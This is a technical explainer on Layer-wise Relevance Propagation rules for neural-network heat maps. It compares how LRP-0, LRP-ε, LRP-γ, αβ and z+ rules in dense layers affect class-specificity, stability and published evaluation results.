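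With Zennit's default ε of 10⁻⁶, a neuron with a pre-activation of 0.1 loses one part in 100,000 of its relevance. One example in Zennit's tutorial *Image Classification with VGG and ResNet* applies LRP-ε with this default to all three dense layers of a VGG network, so those layers effectively use LRP-0. The tutorial also tries ε = 0.1 and an ε scaled to the layer's values, but it uses untrained networks by default, so its heat maps can't show which setting is better.

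Zennit and Julia-XAI describe LRP-0 as the usual rule for upper layers and LRP-ε as the usual rule for middle layers, whereas Samek and colleagues use LRP-ε in the dense layers and report that it works well there. With a tiny default ε such as 10⁻⁶, the two recommendations give the same map.

Captum applies LRP-ε to dense, convolutional and pooling layers by default. When ε is tiny, the resulting explanation of a ReLU network is very close to gradient × input, including its noise.

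The libraries agree on the rule itself. Koenen and Wright compared innsight with Captum, Zennit and the Keras library iNNvestigate on 1,600 small untrained networks, using ε = 0.01. The results from Captum and Zennit differed from innsight's by far less than 10⁻⁶. Those from iNNvestigate also matched, apart from a few deviations, and most of the larger ones occurred in networks with saturated tanh neurons. If two libraries give visibly different LRP-ε maps for the same ReLU network, the value of ε is one of the first things to check.

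Montavon's tutorial instead scales ε to the layer. In the upper convolutional layers of VGG-16, ε is 0.25 times the root mean square of the layer's pre-activations. A neuron whose pre-activation equals the root mean square passes on 80% of its relevance, and one with a tenth of that pre-activation passes on 29%. In the three dense layers, however, the code adds only 10⁻⁹, so they effectively use LRP-0.

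The same tutorial explains a dense network for handwritten digits with ε set to 0.1 times the root mean square. The network has layers of 784, 300, 100 and 10 neurons, so it has three weight matrices, which the code numbers from 0 to 2. The text assigns LRP-0 to the top layer and LRP-ε to the layer just below, but the code applies the scaled ε to matrix 2, the output layer, where ε can only make each map fainter. The code takes the root mean square over all twelve digits in the batch, so the amount of fading for one digit depends on the other eleven.

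An ε that looks large may also change little. Higgs and colleagues used an ε of 0.1, which they call relatively large, in every layer of a dense network with hidden layers of 128, 64 and 64 neurons. Across 500 input states, the relevances still had a correlation of 0.95 with gradient × input. A correlation over so many states can hide large changes in a few of them, and the same ε could change the relevances much more in a network with smaller pre-activations. Knowing that LRP-ε was used in a network's dense layers is therefore not very informative without the value of ε and some indication of how large the pre-activations are.

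## Rules that favour positive contributions, and why they can lose the class

A second family of rules, including the z+ rule that was Montavon and colleagues' earlier default, treats positive and negative contributions differently. This avoids the very large shares of relevance that LRP-0 and LRP-ε can produce when those contributions nearly cancel. The maps are also smoother, but in dense layers these rules tend to give nearly the same map whichever class the user explains.

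### The rules

Write z⁺_jk for a contribution that is positive and z⁻_jk for one that is negative, with zero in place of the other sign. LRP-αβ shares relevance separately over the two groups:

R_j = Σ_k ( α · z⁺_jk / Σ_i z⁺_ik − β · z⁻_jk / Σ_i z⁻_ik ) R_k

The user chooses α ≥ 1 and β ≥ 0 so that α − β = 1, which conserves relevance. With α = 2 and β = 1, a neuron with a relevance of 1 passes 2 to the inputs that contributed positively and −1 to those that contributed negatively, however large the two sums are. Contributions of 1,001 and −1,000, which LRP-ε turned into shares of 910 and −909, become shares of 2 and −1 under this rule. If a neuron has no negative contributions, the second fraction is 0/0 and the rule passes on α times the relevance the neuron received, so software needs a special case.

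Notation varies between papers. *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP* (Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues, 2019) requires α + β = 1, so its β = −1 corresponds to β = 1 in this formula. Other papers write LRP-β and leave α = 1 + β implicit.

The z+ rule is the case α = 1, β = 0. Inputs with negative contributions receive no relevance, and each other input's share is its contribution divided by the sum of the positive contributions.

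LRP-γ moves gradually from LRP-0 towards the z+ rule. It enlarges the positive weights before sharing:

R_j = Σ_k ( a_j (w_jk + γ w⁺_jk) / Σ_i a_i (w_ik + γ w⁺_ik) ) R_k

Here w⁺_jk is the weight if it is positive and zero otherwise. At γ = 0 the rule is LRP-0, and as γ goes to infinity it becomes the z+ rule. For an active hidden neuron without a bias, the denominator is z_k plus γ times the sum of the positive contributions, so it can be small only if the positive contributions are small too. The shares depend only on the proportions among a neuron's contributions, so the rescaling of weights that changed the LRP-ε map does not change them.

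The two groups of rules may be more closely related than they look from their formulas. In *A Game Theoretic Attribution Framework*, Zimmermann, Berend and colleagues (2026) derive gradients and the whole αβ family from the same two-player game on the network's graph.

The flat rule ignores activations and weights and divides a neuron's relevance equally among its inputs. In a convolutional layer this spreads relevance evenly over a small patch, which can make a map easier to read, and practitioners use it near the input. The rule is useless in a dense layer, as Kohlbrenner and colleagues point out. All neurons there have the same inputs, so every input receives the same relevance. In the first dense layer of VGG-16, each of the 25,088 inputs would receive 1/25,088 of the total relevance for every class and photograph, even if its value was zero.

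### What the rules do to two classes

The example network from the discussion of LRP-0 has two classes, A and B, with logits of 3 and 0.5. The table gives the relevances of its three inputs under each rule. The last column is the cosine similarity of the two maps, which is 1 if they have the same pattern, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

| Rule | Relevance for A | Relevance for B | Similarity |
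|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | (24, 8, −29) | (−8, −6, 14.5) | −0.97 |
| LRP-ε, ε = 0.1 in the lower layer | (13.6, 3.2, −14.5) | (−3.2, −3.4, 7.3) | −0.92 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 0.25 | (6.27, 0.14, −3.41) | (0.41, −1.05, 1.14) | −0.13 |
| LRP-αβ, α = 2, β = 1 | (5.33, −1.33, −1) | (1.33, −1.33, 0.5) | 0.77 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 1 | (3.96, −0.02, −0.94) | (0.67, −0.33, 0.16) | 0.81 |
| z+ rule | (2.67, 0.33, 0) | (0.5, 0, 0) | 0.99 |
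| Flat rule | (1, 1, 1) | (0.17, 0.17, 0.17) | 1 |

(For αβ, the two contributions to A are both positive, so the output layer uses the z+ rule there.)

Hidden neuron h2 raises the score for A and lowers the score for B, and x3 suppresses h2. Setting x3 to zero raises A by 29 and lowers B by 14.5, so the opposition between the classes is real. Under the z+ rule, x3 gets no relevance in either map because its only non-zero contribution is negative. The rule also gives h2 no relevance for B, so the main evidence against B is lost in the first propagation step.

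The z+ values are much better in other respects. None exceeds the logit, and the relevance of x1 for A is 2.67, close to the drop of 3 in A when x1 is removed. A user who looked only at the map for A might well prefer the z+ rule.

### Sign reversal at a negative logit

Rules that favour positive contributions assume that the neuron whose relevance they redistribute has a positive pre-activation, but a logit can be negative. Kohlbrenner and colleagues warn that LRP-αβ may then reverse the sign of every relevance value in the layers below.

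If x3 is lowered to 0.9 in the example, the activation of h2 rises to 0.39 and logit B becomes 1 − 1.95 = −0.95. Under the z+ rule, the whole −0.95 goes to h1, the only neuron that contributed positively, and from there to x1. The map therefore shows x1 as evidence against B when it is evidence for B, and h2, which made the logit negative, receives nothing. With α = 2 and β = 1, h1 receives −1.9 and h2 receives 0.95, so both signs are wrong. LRP-0 correctly assigns 1 to h1 and −1.95 to h2.

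Another problem with LRP-γ is that its denominator for B is −0.95 + γ, so the shares grow without limit as γ approaches 0.95 and reverse sign above that value.

The top class of a 1,000-class network seldom has a negative logit. Negative logits are more likely when the user asks about a class that the network rejected, and they are routine in a network with a single output whose sign decides between two classes. Using LRP-0 in the output layer is enough to prevent the reversal, because the problem does not occur in the layers below.

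### Why the class fades with depth

In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) explain why the chosen class loses influence under the z+ rule, given that it enters only at the first step. Each layer's shares form a matrix whose entry in row j and column k is the fraction of R_k that goes to neuron j. Propagating relevance through several layers means multiplying by these matrices in turn. Under the z+ rule no entry is negative, and conservation makes every column sum to 1.

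In a network with two neurons per layer, each neuron might pass 0.7 of its relevance to the neuron directly below it and 0.3 to the other. If one class starts with relevances (1, 0) and another with (0, 1), one layer down they have (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7), so the gap between the classes has shrunk from 1 to 0.4. Each further layer multiplies the gap by 0.4, and after five layers it is about 0.01. If the shares are instead 1.7 and −0.7, which also sum to 1, each layer multiplies the gap by 2.4. Negative shares preserve the difference between the classes, but they would amplify an accidental difference just as much.

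Sixt and colleagues prove more generally that if a sequence of non-negative matrices has a limit, the product of all of them approaches a rank-1 matrix, whose columns are all multiples of a single vector c. The theorem excludes limits with a column of zeros or two columns at right angles. Multiplying a rank-1 matrix by any vector of relevances gives a multiple of c, so the layers above can change the map's brightness or reverse its sign, but not change its pattern.

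In geometric terms, the columns of the first matrix in the proof span a cone, and every later column stays inside it because it is a non-negative mixture of them. The cone narrows with each multiplication. In the example network, h1 shares its relevance in the proportions (1, 0, 0) and h2 in the proportions (2/3, 1/3, 0), two directions that are 27 degrees apart. The z+ map of any new class with a positive logit would lie between these directions, whatever its output-layer weights.

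Real networks have finitely many layers, so the speed of convergence matters more than the limit. Sixt and colleagues simulated chains of random matrices with the layer sizes of VGG-16. Chains of non-negative matrices converged to a single direction, within floating-point precision, after seven multiplications. Convergence was only slightly slower when half the entries were zero.

Dense layers satisfy the theorem's conditions and converge fastest, because all the neurons in a layer share the same inputs. Convolutional layers mix relevance only locally, so the pattern at each position converges first, while the distribution of relevance between distant positions can still depend on the relevance passed down from higher layers.

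### Tests on trained networks

Sixt and colleagues measured the convergence by replacing the relevances at an upper layer with two sets of random numbers, propagating both sets down and computing their cosine similarity at each layer. They tested VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small network with four convolutional and two dense layers, using 200 images and five random vectors per image. Real z+ relevances are probably even more alike than the random ones, because they all have the same sign and so cannot leave the cone.

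The similarity reached at least 0.99 for almost every method with modified propagation rules. The median was above 0.999999 for the z+ rule on the six-layer network. LRP-αβ with the common setting α = 2, β = 1 also converged.

Two further tests used whole explanations. The first compared the maps for the correct class and a randomly chosen class using the structural similarity index (SSIM). This index compares two images patch by patch and gives 1 if they are identical. The converging methods scored very close to 1, while the others scored between 0.4 and 0.8. For one photograph, the z+ maps of VGG-16 for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost indistinguishable.

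The second test replaced the trained weights of VGG-16 with random ones, starting at the last dense layer and working down. Adebayo and colleagues proposed this check in 2018, reasoning that an explanation of a network should change when the network does. The z+ maps barely changed, even after randomisation reached the convolutional layers. Randomising the last layer did sometimes reverse their sign, as expected if a random logit was negative, so the comparison also included the inverted map.

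LRP-0 did not converge, which follows from its equivalence to gradient × input. DeepLIFT, the other clear exception, propagates the differences between activations for the actual input and for a reference input. It tracks positive and negative relevance separately, but negative weights in each linear layer turn one into the other. When Sixt and colleagues removed this exchange, DeepLIFT converged too. LRP-αβ with α = 5 and β = 4 converged less strongly on VGG-16 but still considerably on ResNet-50, and its maps were noisier.

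A map can avoid convergence and still be of little use for telling classes apart. Kohlbrenner and colleagues show VGG-16 maps for "tiger cat" and "Bernese mountain dog" in one photograph of both animals. With LRP-0 in every layer, the two maps are very noisy and highlight much the same areas, so a viewer can hardly see the class information in their values.

One compromise is to use LRP-0 in the dense layers and LRP-αβ in the convolutional ones. In VGG-16, Sixt and colleagues found that random relevances then stayed distinct through the dense layers and began to align in the layers that used LRP-αβ. The dense layers could still make one region of the map brighter than another, but had little influence on which details stood out within a region. This may be enough to separate a cat from a dog beside it, but it would be a poor way to find out which part of the cat's face mattered. On ResNet-50,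 the compromise did not prevent global convergence, partly because the last convolutional layers work on a 7 × 7 grid, where a few 3 × 3 filters connect almost all positions.

### Subtracting the map of the other classes

Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018) noticed the problem earlier, in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*. They applied the z+ rule to all layers above the first in AlexNet, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. For each network, they explained the three most probable classes and a random group of ten classes from the top hundred, and all four maps looked nearly the same.

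They blamed the ReLUs and pooling steps because these determine which neurons can receive relevance, whatever the class. Sixt and colleagues reject this explanation, and the example network supports their view. The same two hidden neurons are active for A and B under every rule, yet the LRP-0 maps are almost opposites.

The remedy of Gu and colleagues, contrastive LRP, computes a second map for everything other than the chosen class and subtracts it:

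R_contrastive = max(0, R − R_other)

One version obtains the second map by spreading the chosen class's logit evenly over all the other classes. Another reverses the signs of the weights into the chosen output neuron. Both maps start from the same total relevance, which is conserved, so they can be compared without rescaling. In photographs containing both zebras and elephants, the plain z+ maps showed both animals whichever class was chosen, while the contrastive maps showed only the animal from the chosen class.

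The contrastive method also distinguished between individual neurons in the dense layers. Gu and colleagues explained eight active neurons in the first dense layer of VGG-16 for a photograph of a toy shop. The z+ rule gave eight nearly identical maps, but the contrastive maps highlighted a lion, a gorilla and a panda for three of the neurons, and other toys or parts of toys for the rest. Covering the spot with the highest relevance for one neuron usually reduced that neuron's activation more than the others'.

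The gain was smaller in a test that covered the single most relevant spot for the correct class in each of 50,000 images. On VGG-16, the class score fell by an average of 0.371 with the plain z+ maps and by 0.384 or 0.391 with the two contrastive versions. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals at every ReLU, produced a larger fall of 0.448, although its maps hardly depend on the class. Most images in the test contain one object, so a method can score well by finding that object without distinguishing classes.

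Subtraction can't restore information that both maps lack. In the example, the z+ map for A is (2.67, 0.33, 0), and the map for B, starting with the same total of 3, is (3, 0, 0). The contrastive map for A is therefore (0, 0.33, 0). It picks out x2, whose removal narrows A's lead over B from 2.5 to 2, but still assigns no relevance to x3, which affects that lead far more than any other input.

If the product of the matrices had rank exactly 1, the two maps would be identical. Contrastive LRP therefore displays only the difference that remains before convergence is complete, and Sixt and colleagues conclude that it leaves the underlying problem unsolved. They say the same of a related method that introduces negative shares only in the output layer, because its maps would lose the class again if there were more dense layers below that layer.

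### The dispute over randomised weights

The randomisation test has attracted more criticism than the theorem. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) opens by reporting that Guided Backpropagation and several variants of LRP do badly when the weights are randomised from the top down, yet clearly beat the gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients in a version of pixel-flipping that blurs image patches. The comparison covered three networks and 1,000 ImageNet images.

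Part of the discrepancy comes from the similarity measure, SSIM. It includes the covariance between two maps, so it is close to zero for any two maps of unrelated noise. A method that returned random pixels would therefore score extremely well on the test. Binder and colleagues argue that gradient-based methods do well in the test partly because shattered gradients resemble noise.

Randomising the upper layers also leaves the activations that enter them unchanged. If the lower layers do not respond to a patch of plain lake surface, the upper layers cannot respond to it either, so a faithful map should leave that patch blank both before and after randomisation. Strongly activated neurons also tend to dominate the output when the weights are random. Binder and colleagues calculate how likely a group of weak activations is to outweigh a group of strong ones. If the groups are equal in size and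 the strong activations are at least ten times larger, the probability is at most about 3%. With a hundred times as many weak activations as strong ones, it can be up to 25%.

They illustrate this with VGG-16, using LRP-0 in the dense layers and LRP-γ in the convolutional ones. After they randomised everything above layer 12, faces, hats and the outline of a fish still stood out. So it is normal for some features to persist even with a rule that preserves the class in the dense layers. They accept that an explanation should change when the weights do, and object only to ranking methods by how much their explanations change.

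These are good reasons not to treat a low SSIM as a sign of quality, but they are a much weaker defence of the z+ rule in dense layers. Noise can explain why gradient maps score low, but not why z+ maps score close to 1. Two of the tests by Sixt and colleagues also keep the trained network unchanged. One changes the class being explained, and the other changes the relevances passed down through the network. Strong activations should make the maps for a cat and a dog somewhat similar, but not indistinguishable.

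Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, offer a different mechanism that does not need non-negative matrices. An active neuron's weight vector points to the same side as its input, since otherwise its pre-activation would be negative. The gradient adds up these vectors with positive and negative coefficients, so the terms largely cancel. If a rule discards the negative terms, the remaining vectors all lean towards the input, and their sum resembles it. Zheng and colleagues prove this for one wide hidden layer with random weights that favour no direction. They also argue that alignment in one layer improves alignment in the layer below. Random weights produce this alignment as well as trained ones do, so randomising the upper layers has little effect on the map.

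This account also covers Guided Backpropagation, whose matrices contain negative entries. To test it against the rank-1 account, Zheng and colleagues deleted most of the weights in the upper layers of VGG-16 instead of randomising them. The maps lost much of their content, although on their reading of the rank-1 account the maps should not have changed. This result counts against a strong version of the rank-1 account, in which nothing in the upper layers can affect the map. It is weaker evidence against the theorem, because nearly empty matrices may be among the cases the theorem excludes, and because convergence in convolutional layers is mostly local.

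A second experiment addressed the argument about strong activations by propagating relevance from only the strongest or only the weakest 10% of a layer's active neurons. The two maps differed when relevance was propagated from the lower layers but were the same when it was propagated from the upper layers. Alignment would produce this result, but so would a product of matrices with nearly rank 1. The two accounts may describe the same behaviour at different levels, and both imply that discarding negative terms in the dense layers removes most of what distinguishes one class from another.

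### Bounded values

The same rules have an advantage that LRP-0 and LRP-ε lack, which is that the size of the relevances has a limit that does not depend on the weights. Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan (2025), in *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions*, start the backward pass with a total relevance of 1. Under the z+ rule every relevance then lies between 0 and 1. For LRP-αβ with β > 0 and n layers, the relevances lie in a range no wider than

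2ⁿ⁻¹ (1 + 2β)(1 + β)ⁿ⁻¹

The corresponding limit for the gradient is 2Lⁿ⁻¹ times the product of the norms of all the weight matrices, where L is the steepest slope of the activation function (1 for ReLU). A norm measures the overall size of the weights, and the product can be very large. LRP-γ has a limit similar to that of LRP-αβ if γ is large enough to curb the negative contributions to each neuron.

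The limits are loose for every rule except the z+ rule. With β = 1, the formula gives a limit of 48 for three dense layers and about 3.2 billion for the sixteen layers of VGG-16.

The limits matter most when averaging maps over many altered copies of an image, such as copies with added noise or shifted colours. The average's error shrinks with the square root of the number of copies under any of these rules. But the number of copies that guarantees a given precision grows with the square of the range, so a narrower range can greatly reduce the computation.

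To test this, Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan took 1,000 ImageNet images and made two separate sets of 25, 50 or 100 altered copies of each. They averaged the maps within each set and measured the distance between the two averages. They used ResNet-50, EfficientNet-V2-S and the transformer Swin-V2-Tiny. The median distance for gradient × input was at least 337 times as large as for the z+ rule, and up to 38,000 times as large on the transformer.

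Most of this gap comes from differences in scale. The positive and negative values of gradient × input can be far larger than the logit, while the z+ relevances in the analysis add up to 1. Rescaling the averages to the same length reduced the ratio to between about 2 and 9. For β = 1, the ratio was between 0.9 and 3.5, so gradient × input was slightly more stable in some cases. LRP-γ with γ = 100 or 1,000 was less stable than gradient × input on the transformer, with ratios between 0.2 and 0.8. The experiment did not include LRP-ε.

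Stability is also of doubtful value in a rule that loses the class. The flat rule in a dense layer would be perfectly stable, since its pattern never changes. Binder, Takmil-Homayouni and Dogan themselves suggest that their bound explains why randomising the upper layers changes LRP maps so little.

However, too little emphasis on positive contributions can also reduce faithfulness. The supplement to the 2026 version of *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* reports that this happened in pixel-flipping tests on the same three networks when β was too high or γ too low. ResNet-50 has only one dense layer at the top, so its result mainly supports favouring positive contributions in the convolutional layers.

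## What comparisons of rules have found

Most published advice is to use LRP-0 or LRP-ε in the dense layers and to reserve rules that favour positive contributions for the convolutional layers. Few experiments have tested this advice by changing only the dense-layer rule, and their results do not all agree.

### The published advice

In *Understanding and Comparing Deep Neural Networks for Age and Gender Classification*, Lapuschkin, Müller and colleagues (2017) used LRP to find which parts of a face four image classifiers relied on. They applied LRP-ε with ε = 0.01 in the dense layers and LRP-αβ with α = 2 and β = 1 in the convolutional layers. They argued that the dense layers act as the classifier and that LRP-ε represents the linear mappings of those layers truthfully. They treated positive and negative contributions separately in the convolutional layers because the ReLUs there already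 filter out weak activations. They did not compare this combination of rules with any other.

A 2019 overview of LRP assigns LRP-0 to the upper layers, LRP-ε to the middle layers and LRP-γ to the lower layers, partly because of an argument about entangled concepts. Kohlbrenner and colleagues describe a slightly different practice, which they say emerged tacitly from how the heat maps looked. Samek and colleagues prefer LRP-ε for both the dense layers and the topmost convolutional layers.

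| Advice | Dense layers | Convolutional layers |
|---|---|---|
| Lapuschkin and colleagues | LRP-ε, ε = 0.01 | LRP-αβ, α = 2; flat rule in some of the lowest |
| 2019 overview | LRP-0, if they count as upper layers | LRP-ε, then LRP-γ or LRP-αβ |
| Kohlbrenner and colleagues | LRP-ε with ε far below 1, or LRP-0 | LRP-αβ, α = 1 or 2; usually the flat rule at the input |
| Samek and colleagues | LRP-0 at the very top, otherwise LRP-ε | LRP-ε in the topmost, then LRP-αβ or LRP-γ |

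The first three rows of the table describe almost the same treatment of the dense layers, unless the pre-activations are very small. For a single class, the choice between LRP-0 and LRP-ε matters in at most two of VGG-16's dense layers. With ε = 0.01, a neuron in those layers with a pre-activation of 1 still passes on 99% of its relevance. The fourth row differs from the others only if ε is a sizeable fraction of the typical pre-activation. Samek and colleagues give no value of ε for image classifiers, though they use 0.001 for a recurrent network. The four rows are also not independent opinions, since Wojciech Samek co-authored all four sources.

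The last of these works contains a larger disagreement. For an unfamiliar ReLU network or task, Samek and colleagues suggest starting with the z+ rule in every hidden layer, including dense ones, because it has no parameter to set. They concede that its maps tend to be too unselective on a typical image classifier, but report that it did well in other uses, such as deciding which parts of a network to prune. The most important comparison in practice is therefore between the z+ rule and a rule close to LRP-0.

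### What the tests measure

Pixel-flipping comes closest to testing faithfulness, but it uses only the ranking of the pixels. In the three-input example network, LRP-0 gives relevances of 24, 8 and −29 for class A, and the z+ rule gives 2.67, 0.33 and 0. Both rank the inputs in the same order, so both produce the same curve, in which the logit drops from 3 to 0 when x1 is set to zero and stays there. The curve doesn't show that LRP-0 treats the third input as strong evidence against A while the z+ rule gives it no relevance.

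For class B, setting the top-ranked input to zero does separate the two rules. LRP-0 ranks x3 first, and setting x3 to zero lowers the logit from 0.5 to −14. The z+ rule ranks x1 first, and setting x1 to zero lowers the logit only to 0.

Another test, faithfulness correlation, also accounts for the size of the relevances. *Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (Pahde, Yolcu and colleagues, 2022) describes it as replacing random sets of inputs with a neutral value and correlating each set's total relevance with the change in the output. If each set is a single input of the example network, the correlation for A is 0.98 under LRP-0 and 0.68 under the z+ rule. Three inputs are far too few for a real test, but the example shows that one faithfulness test can give two rules different scores when another gives them the same score.

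Removing pixels also produces images unlike any in the training data. In *Towards Ground Truth Evaluation of Visual Explanations*, Osman, Arras and Samek (2020) warn that the network's output on such images may be unreliable. They also object that a removal test tracks how the output changes, whereas an explanation should account for the current output.

Localisation tests leave the image intact and measure how much of the relevance falls inside a box drawn around the object. A high score indicates faithfulness only if the network used the object. Samek and colleagues mention a competition-winning model that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the photographs. For that model, a faithful map would highlight the tag and score worse than an unfaithful map that outlined the horse.

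Synthetic images reduce this problem but don't remove it. Their designer can make sure only one object in a scene determines the correct answer. If a network then answers nearly every question correctly, it has probably used that object, though perhaps only part of it or its shadow.

Pahde and colleagues sort the available tests into five families: faithfulness, localisation, robustness to small changes in the input, complexity (how concise the map is) and randomisation. The randomisation family includes a comparison of maps for two classes, like the one by Sixt and colleagues, which is directly relevant to whether a rule loses information about the class. They note that researchers have not agreed on which test to use and that some of the objectives contradict each other. A claim that one rule is best is therefore hard to interpret unless the reader knows which test was used.

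### Changing only the dense-layer rule

Kohlbrenner and colleagues wanted to put numbers on a practice that people had judged by eye. Their basic score is the share of the positive relevance that falls inside the object's bounding box,

μ = R_in / R_total

A large object makes this easy, because a map spread evenly over the whole image already scores 0.5 if the box covers half of it. A second score corrects for size:

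μ_w = μ · S_total / S_in

where S_total is the area of the image and S_in the area of the box. An evenly spread map now scores 1 whatever the size of the box. If the box covers a quarter of the image and holds half the relevance, μ_w is 2. The highest possible value is 4 for that box and 100 for a box covering 1% of the image, so a few small objects can have a strong influence on the average.

The experiments on Pascal VOC 2007 used CaffeNet, an older classifier that, like VGG-16, ends in three dense layers. The dataset has about 10,000 photographs, many with objects of several classes, which gave about 15,000 pairs of an image and a class. The experiments on ImageNet used VGG-16 and the 50,000 validation images, each labelled with one class. All explanations were for the true class, whether or not the network had predicted it.

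To check that the networks relied on the objects, Kohlbrenner and colleagues covered either the object or its surroundings with the average colour and measured the change in the logit. Covering the object consistently lowered the logit more than covering its surroundings did, especially for small objects. The box is therefore a reasonable target on average, although the network may not have relied on the object in a given photograph.

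The comparison included LRP-0 in every layer, LRP-αβ in every layer, and composites with LRP-αβ only in the convolutional layers. Some of the composites also changed the rule at the input. Leaving those aside gives pairs of methods that differ only in the dense layers, with these values of μ_w:

| Dataset and network | Rule in the convolutional layers | Same rule in the dense layers | LRP-0 or small ε in the dense layers | Change |
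|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC, CaffeNet | α = 1 (z+ rule) | 1.486 | 2.664 | +79% |
| Pascal VOC, CaffeNet | α = 2 | 1.843 | 2.475 | +34% |
| ImageNet, VGG-16 | α = 1 (z+ rule) | 1.609 | 1.704 | +6% |

The Pascal VOC results are the best direct evidence against using the z+ rule in dense layers. They also show that the better choice of α for the convolutional layers depends on the rule used in the dense layers. When the whole network uses one rule, α = 2 does better than α = 1, probably because its negative shares preserve a little more class-specific information. When the dense layers preserve that information by using LRP-0 or a small ε, α = 1 does better.

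On ImageNet, the gain is small, and the unweighted score μ falls slightly. Two of the ImageNet rows in the paper's table have the same label, so these results are worth checking against the published version before anyone relies on them. A small gain is expected, though, because when each image has one labelled class, as in the test by Gu and colleagues, finding the most prominent object is usually enough. A photograph of a person on a horse is a harder test, because the map for "horse" has to leave out the rider. The two networks also differ, so the number of classes per image may not be the whole explanation.

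Sign reversal could account for part of the Pascal VOC gap, since the network may have given negative logits to some classes that were present. A reversed z+ map contains no positive relevance, leaving nothing for a score based on positive relevance to measure. This would be a real fault of the z+ rule in the output layer, but separate from the gradual loss of class information in the layers below.

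Another map in the same paper uses the flat rule in all of VGG-16's convolutional and pooling layers, so any difference between the maps for two classes must come from the dense layers. For the photograph with a tiger cat and a Bernese mountain dog, the result is a coarse blob, because the detail in an ordinary composite map comes from the convolutional layers. The blob still falls on the correct animal, so the dense layers, explained with LRP-0 or a small ε, carry enough information to distinguish the two animals, even though VGG-16 learned from images with a single label each.

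These comparisons do not distinguish LRP-0 from LRP-ε. Kohlbrenner and colleagues left out LRP-ε applied to the whole network because its results matched those of LRP-0, and they treated the two rules as interchangeable in the dense layers of the composites.

### A case where the z+ rule did better

Osman and colleagues got a different result with a network that answers questions about computer-generated scenes. Each scene contains three to ten simple solids on a grey surface, and a typical question is what material the tiny cyan sphere is made of. The benchmark, later named CLEVR-XAI, has 39,761 simple questions, each about a single object whose exact pixels are known.

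The network is a Relation Network. Four convolutional layers process the image, and a recurrent network encodes the question. The model pairs positions from the last convolutional layer, attaches the encoded question to each pair and passes the result through four dense layers. It sums the outputs for all the pairs, and three more dense layers map the sum to one of 28 answers. The network answers 98.2% of the simple questions correctly.

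Osman and colleagues scored each map by mass accuracy and rank accuracy. Mass accuracy is the share of relevance on the target object. Rank accuracy is the fraction of the K highest-scoring pixels that lie on the object, where K is the number of pixels in the object. The average object covers 428 of the 16,384 pixels, so a map with evenly spread relevance would have a mass accuracy of about 0.03.

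The best version of LRP used the z+ rule in every hidden layer, with a special rule for pixel values at the input. Its mass accuracy was 0.85 and its rank accuracy 0.72, compared with 0.43 and 0.31 for gradient × input. Composites with LRP-ε in the last three dense layers were slightly worse or equal. They were equal on questions about colour, which can be answered only by looking at the object in question. LRP-ε in all seven dense layers was consistently worse, and LRP-ε in the whole network did very badly. Osman and colleagues do not give the composites' scores, so the size of these differences is unknown.

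Because ε was only 0.001, this in effect compared the z+ rule with something very close to LRP-0. The harm from extending LRP-ε to all seven dense layers fits the argument from gradient shattering. The formula of Balduzzi and colleagues gives a correlation between gradients of about 1/4 below the last three layers and 1/64 below all seven. Those figures apply to untrained networks, but they suggest that the number of dense layers matters as well as their type.

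The result is weaker evidence for the z+ rule than it seems, because the test hardly depends on which class is being explained. If the question is "What colour is the small ball?", the relevant object is the ball whether one explains the answer "yellow" or "brown". The z+ rule uses the activations of the seven dense layers, which all depend on the question because it enters the network just below them. A rule could give identical maps for all 28 answers and still get a perfect score. On Pascal VOC, by contrast, the relevant part of the image usually changes with the class.

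The experiment does not settle the dispute about convergence. Osman and colleagues write that they could not confirm, in their 12-layer network, that the convergence described by Sixt and colleagues harms the quality of explanations. But their test measures whether the map highlights the right object, and a map can do this even when it no longer depends on which class is being explained.

The treatment of negative relevance may also have favoured the z+ rule. Most of the formulas that combine the relevance of a pixel's three colour channels into one number ignore its sign. If a second ball in the scene counted as evidence against the network's answer, a signed rule could correctly give it negative relevance, but the score would treat this as relevance in the wrong place. The z+ rule avoids this penalty because it never assigns negative relevance when the logit is positive. This is probably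 only part of the explanation, since Osman and colleagues chose the best formula for each method and one of the options kept only positive totals.

The masks also only approximate what the network used. In one scene, the network gave "brown" as the colour of a yellow rubber ball, and all eleven methods scored 0.0 because their relevance lay elsewhere, apparently on a small brown cylinder. The maps probably showed correctly what the network had used, despite their scores. Osman and colleagues therefore chose the settings for each method using only correctly answered questions. Among the questions that the network answered with very high confidence, the mass accuracy of the best LRP version rose from 0.85 to 0.90, which supports the idea that the score partly reflects what the network was doing.

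### Batch normalisation

Batch normalisation, which many networks contain, can change the outcome of such comparisons. It shifts and rescales each activation by constants that are fixed once training ends. In the Relation Network, it comes after the ReLU, so the values that enter the first dense layer can be negative.

Suppose normalisation subtracts 3 from an activation of 1, and the resulting −2 meets a weight of 1 in the dense layer. Its contribution is −2, so the z+ rule assigns it no relevance. Merging the normalisation into the dense layer leaves the network's outputs unchanged, but the activation then contributes 1 and the layer's bias absorbs the remaining −3. The z+ rule now treats the same neuron as positive evidence. The LRP-0 result also changes, because part of the relevance now goes to the bias.

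Pahde and colleagues call this merging "canonisation" and worked out how to do it for several architectures. In the Relation Network, the last normalisation layer must be merged into the first dense layer, but only into the weights applied to image features, because the other weights are applied to the question. They found that canonisation generally helped, but its effect depended on which aspect of an explanation they measured. Osman and colleagues had tried merging on their own Relation Network and saw no improvement. A comparison of dense-layer rules in a network with batch normalisation should therefore report whether the layers were merged first.

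### Searching for the best settings

The alternative to general advice is to choose the rules for each network by experiment. An LRP tutorial from TU Berlin shows how the main candidates fit into one formula:

R_j = Σ_k ( a_j ρ(w_jk) / (ε + Σ_i a_i ρ(w_ik)) ) R_k

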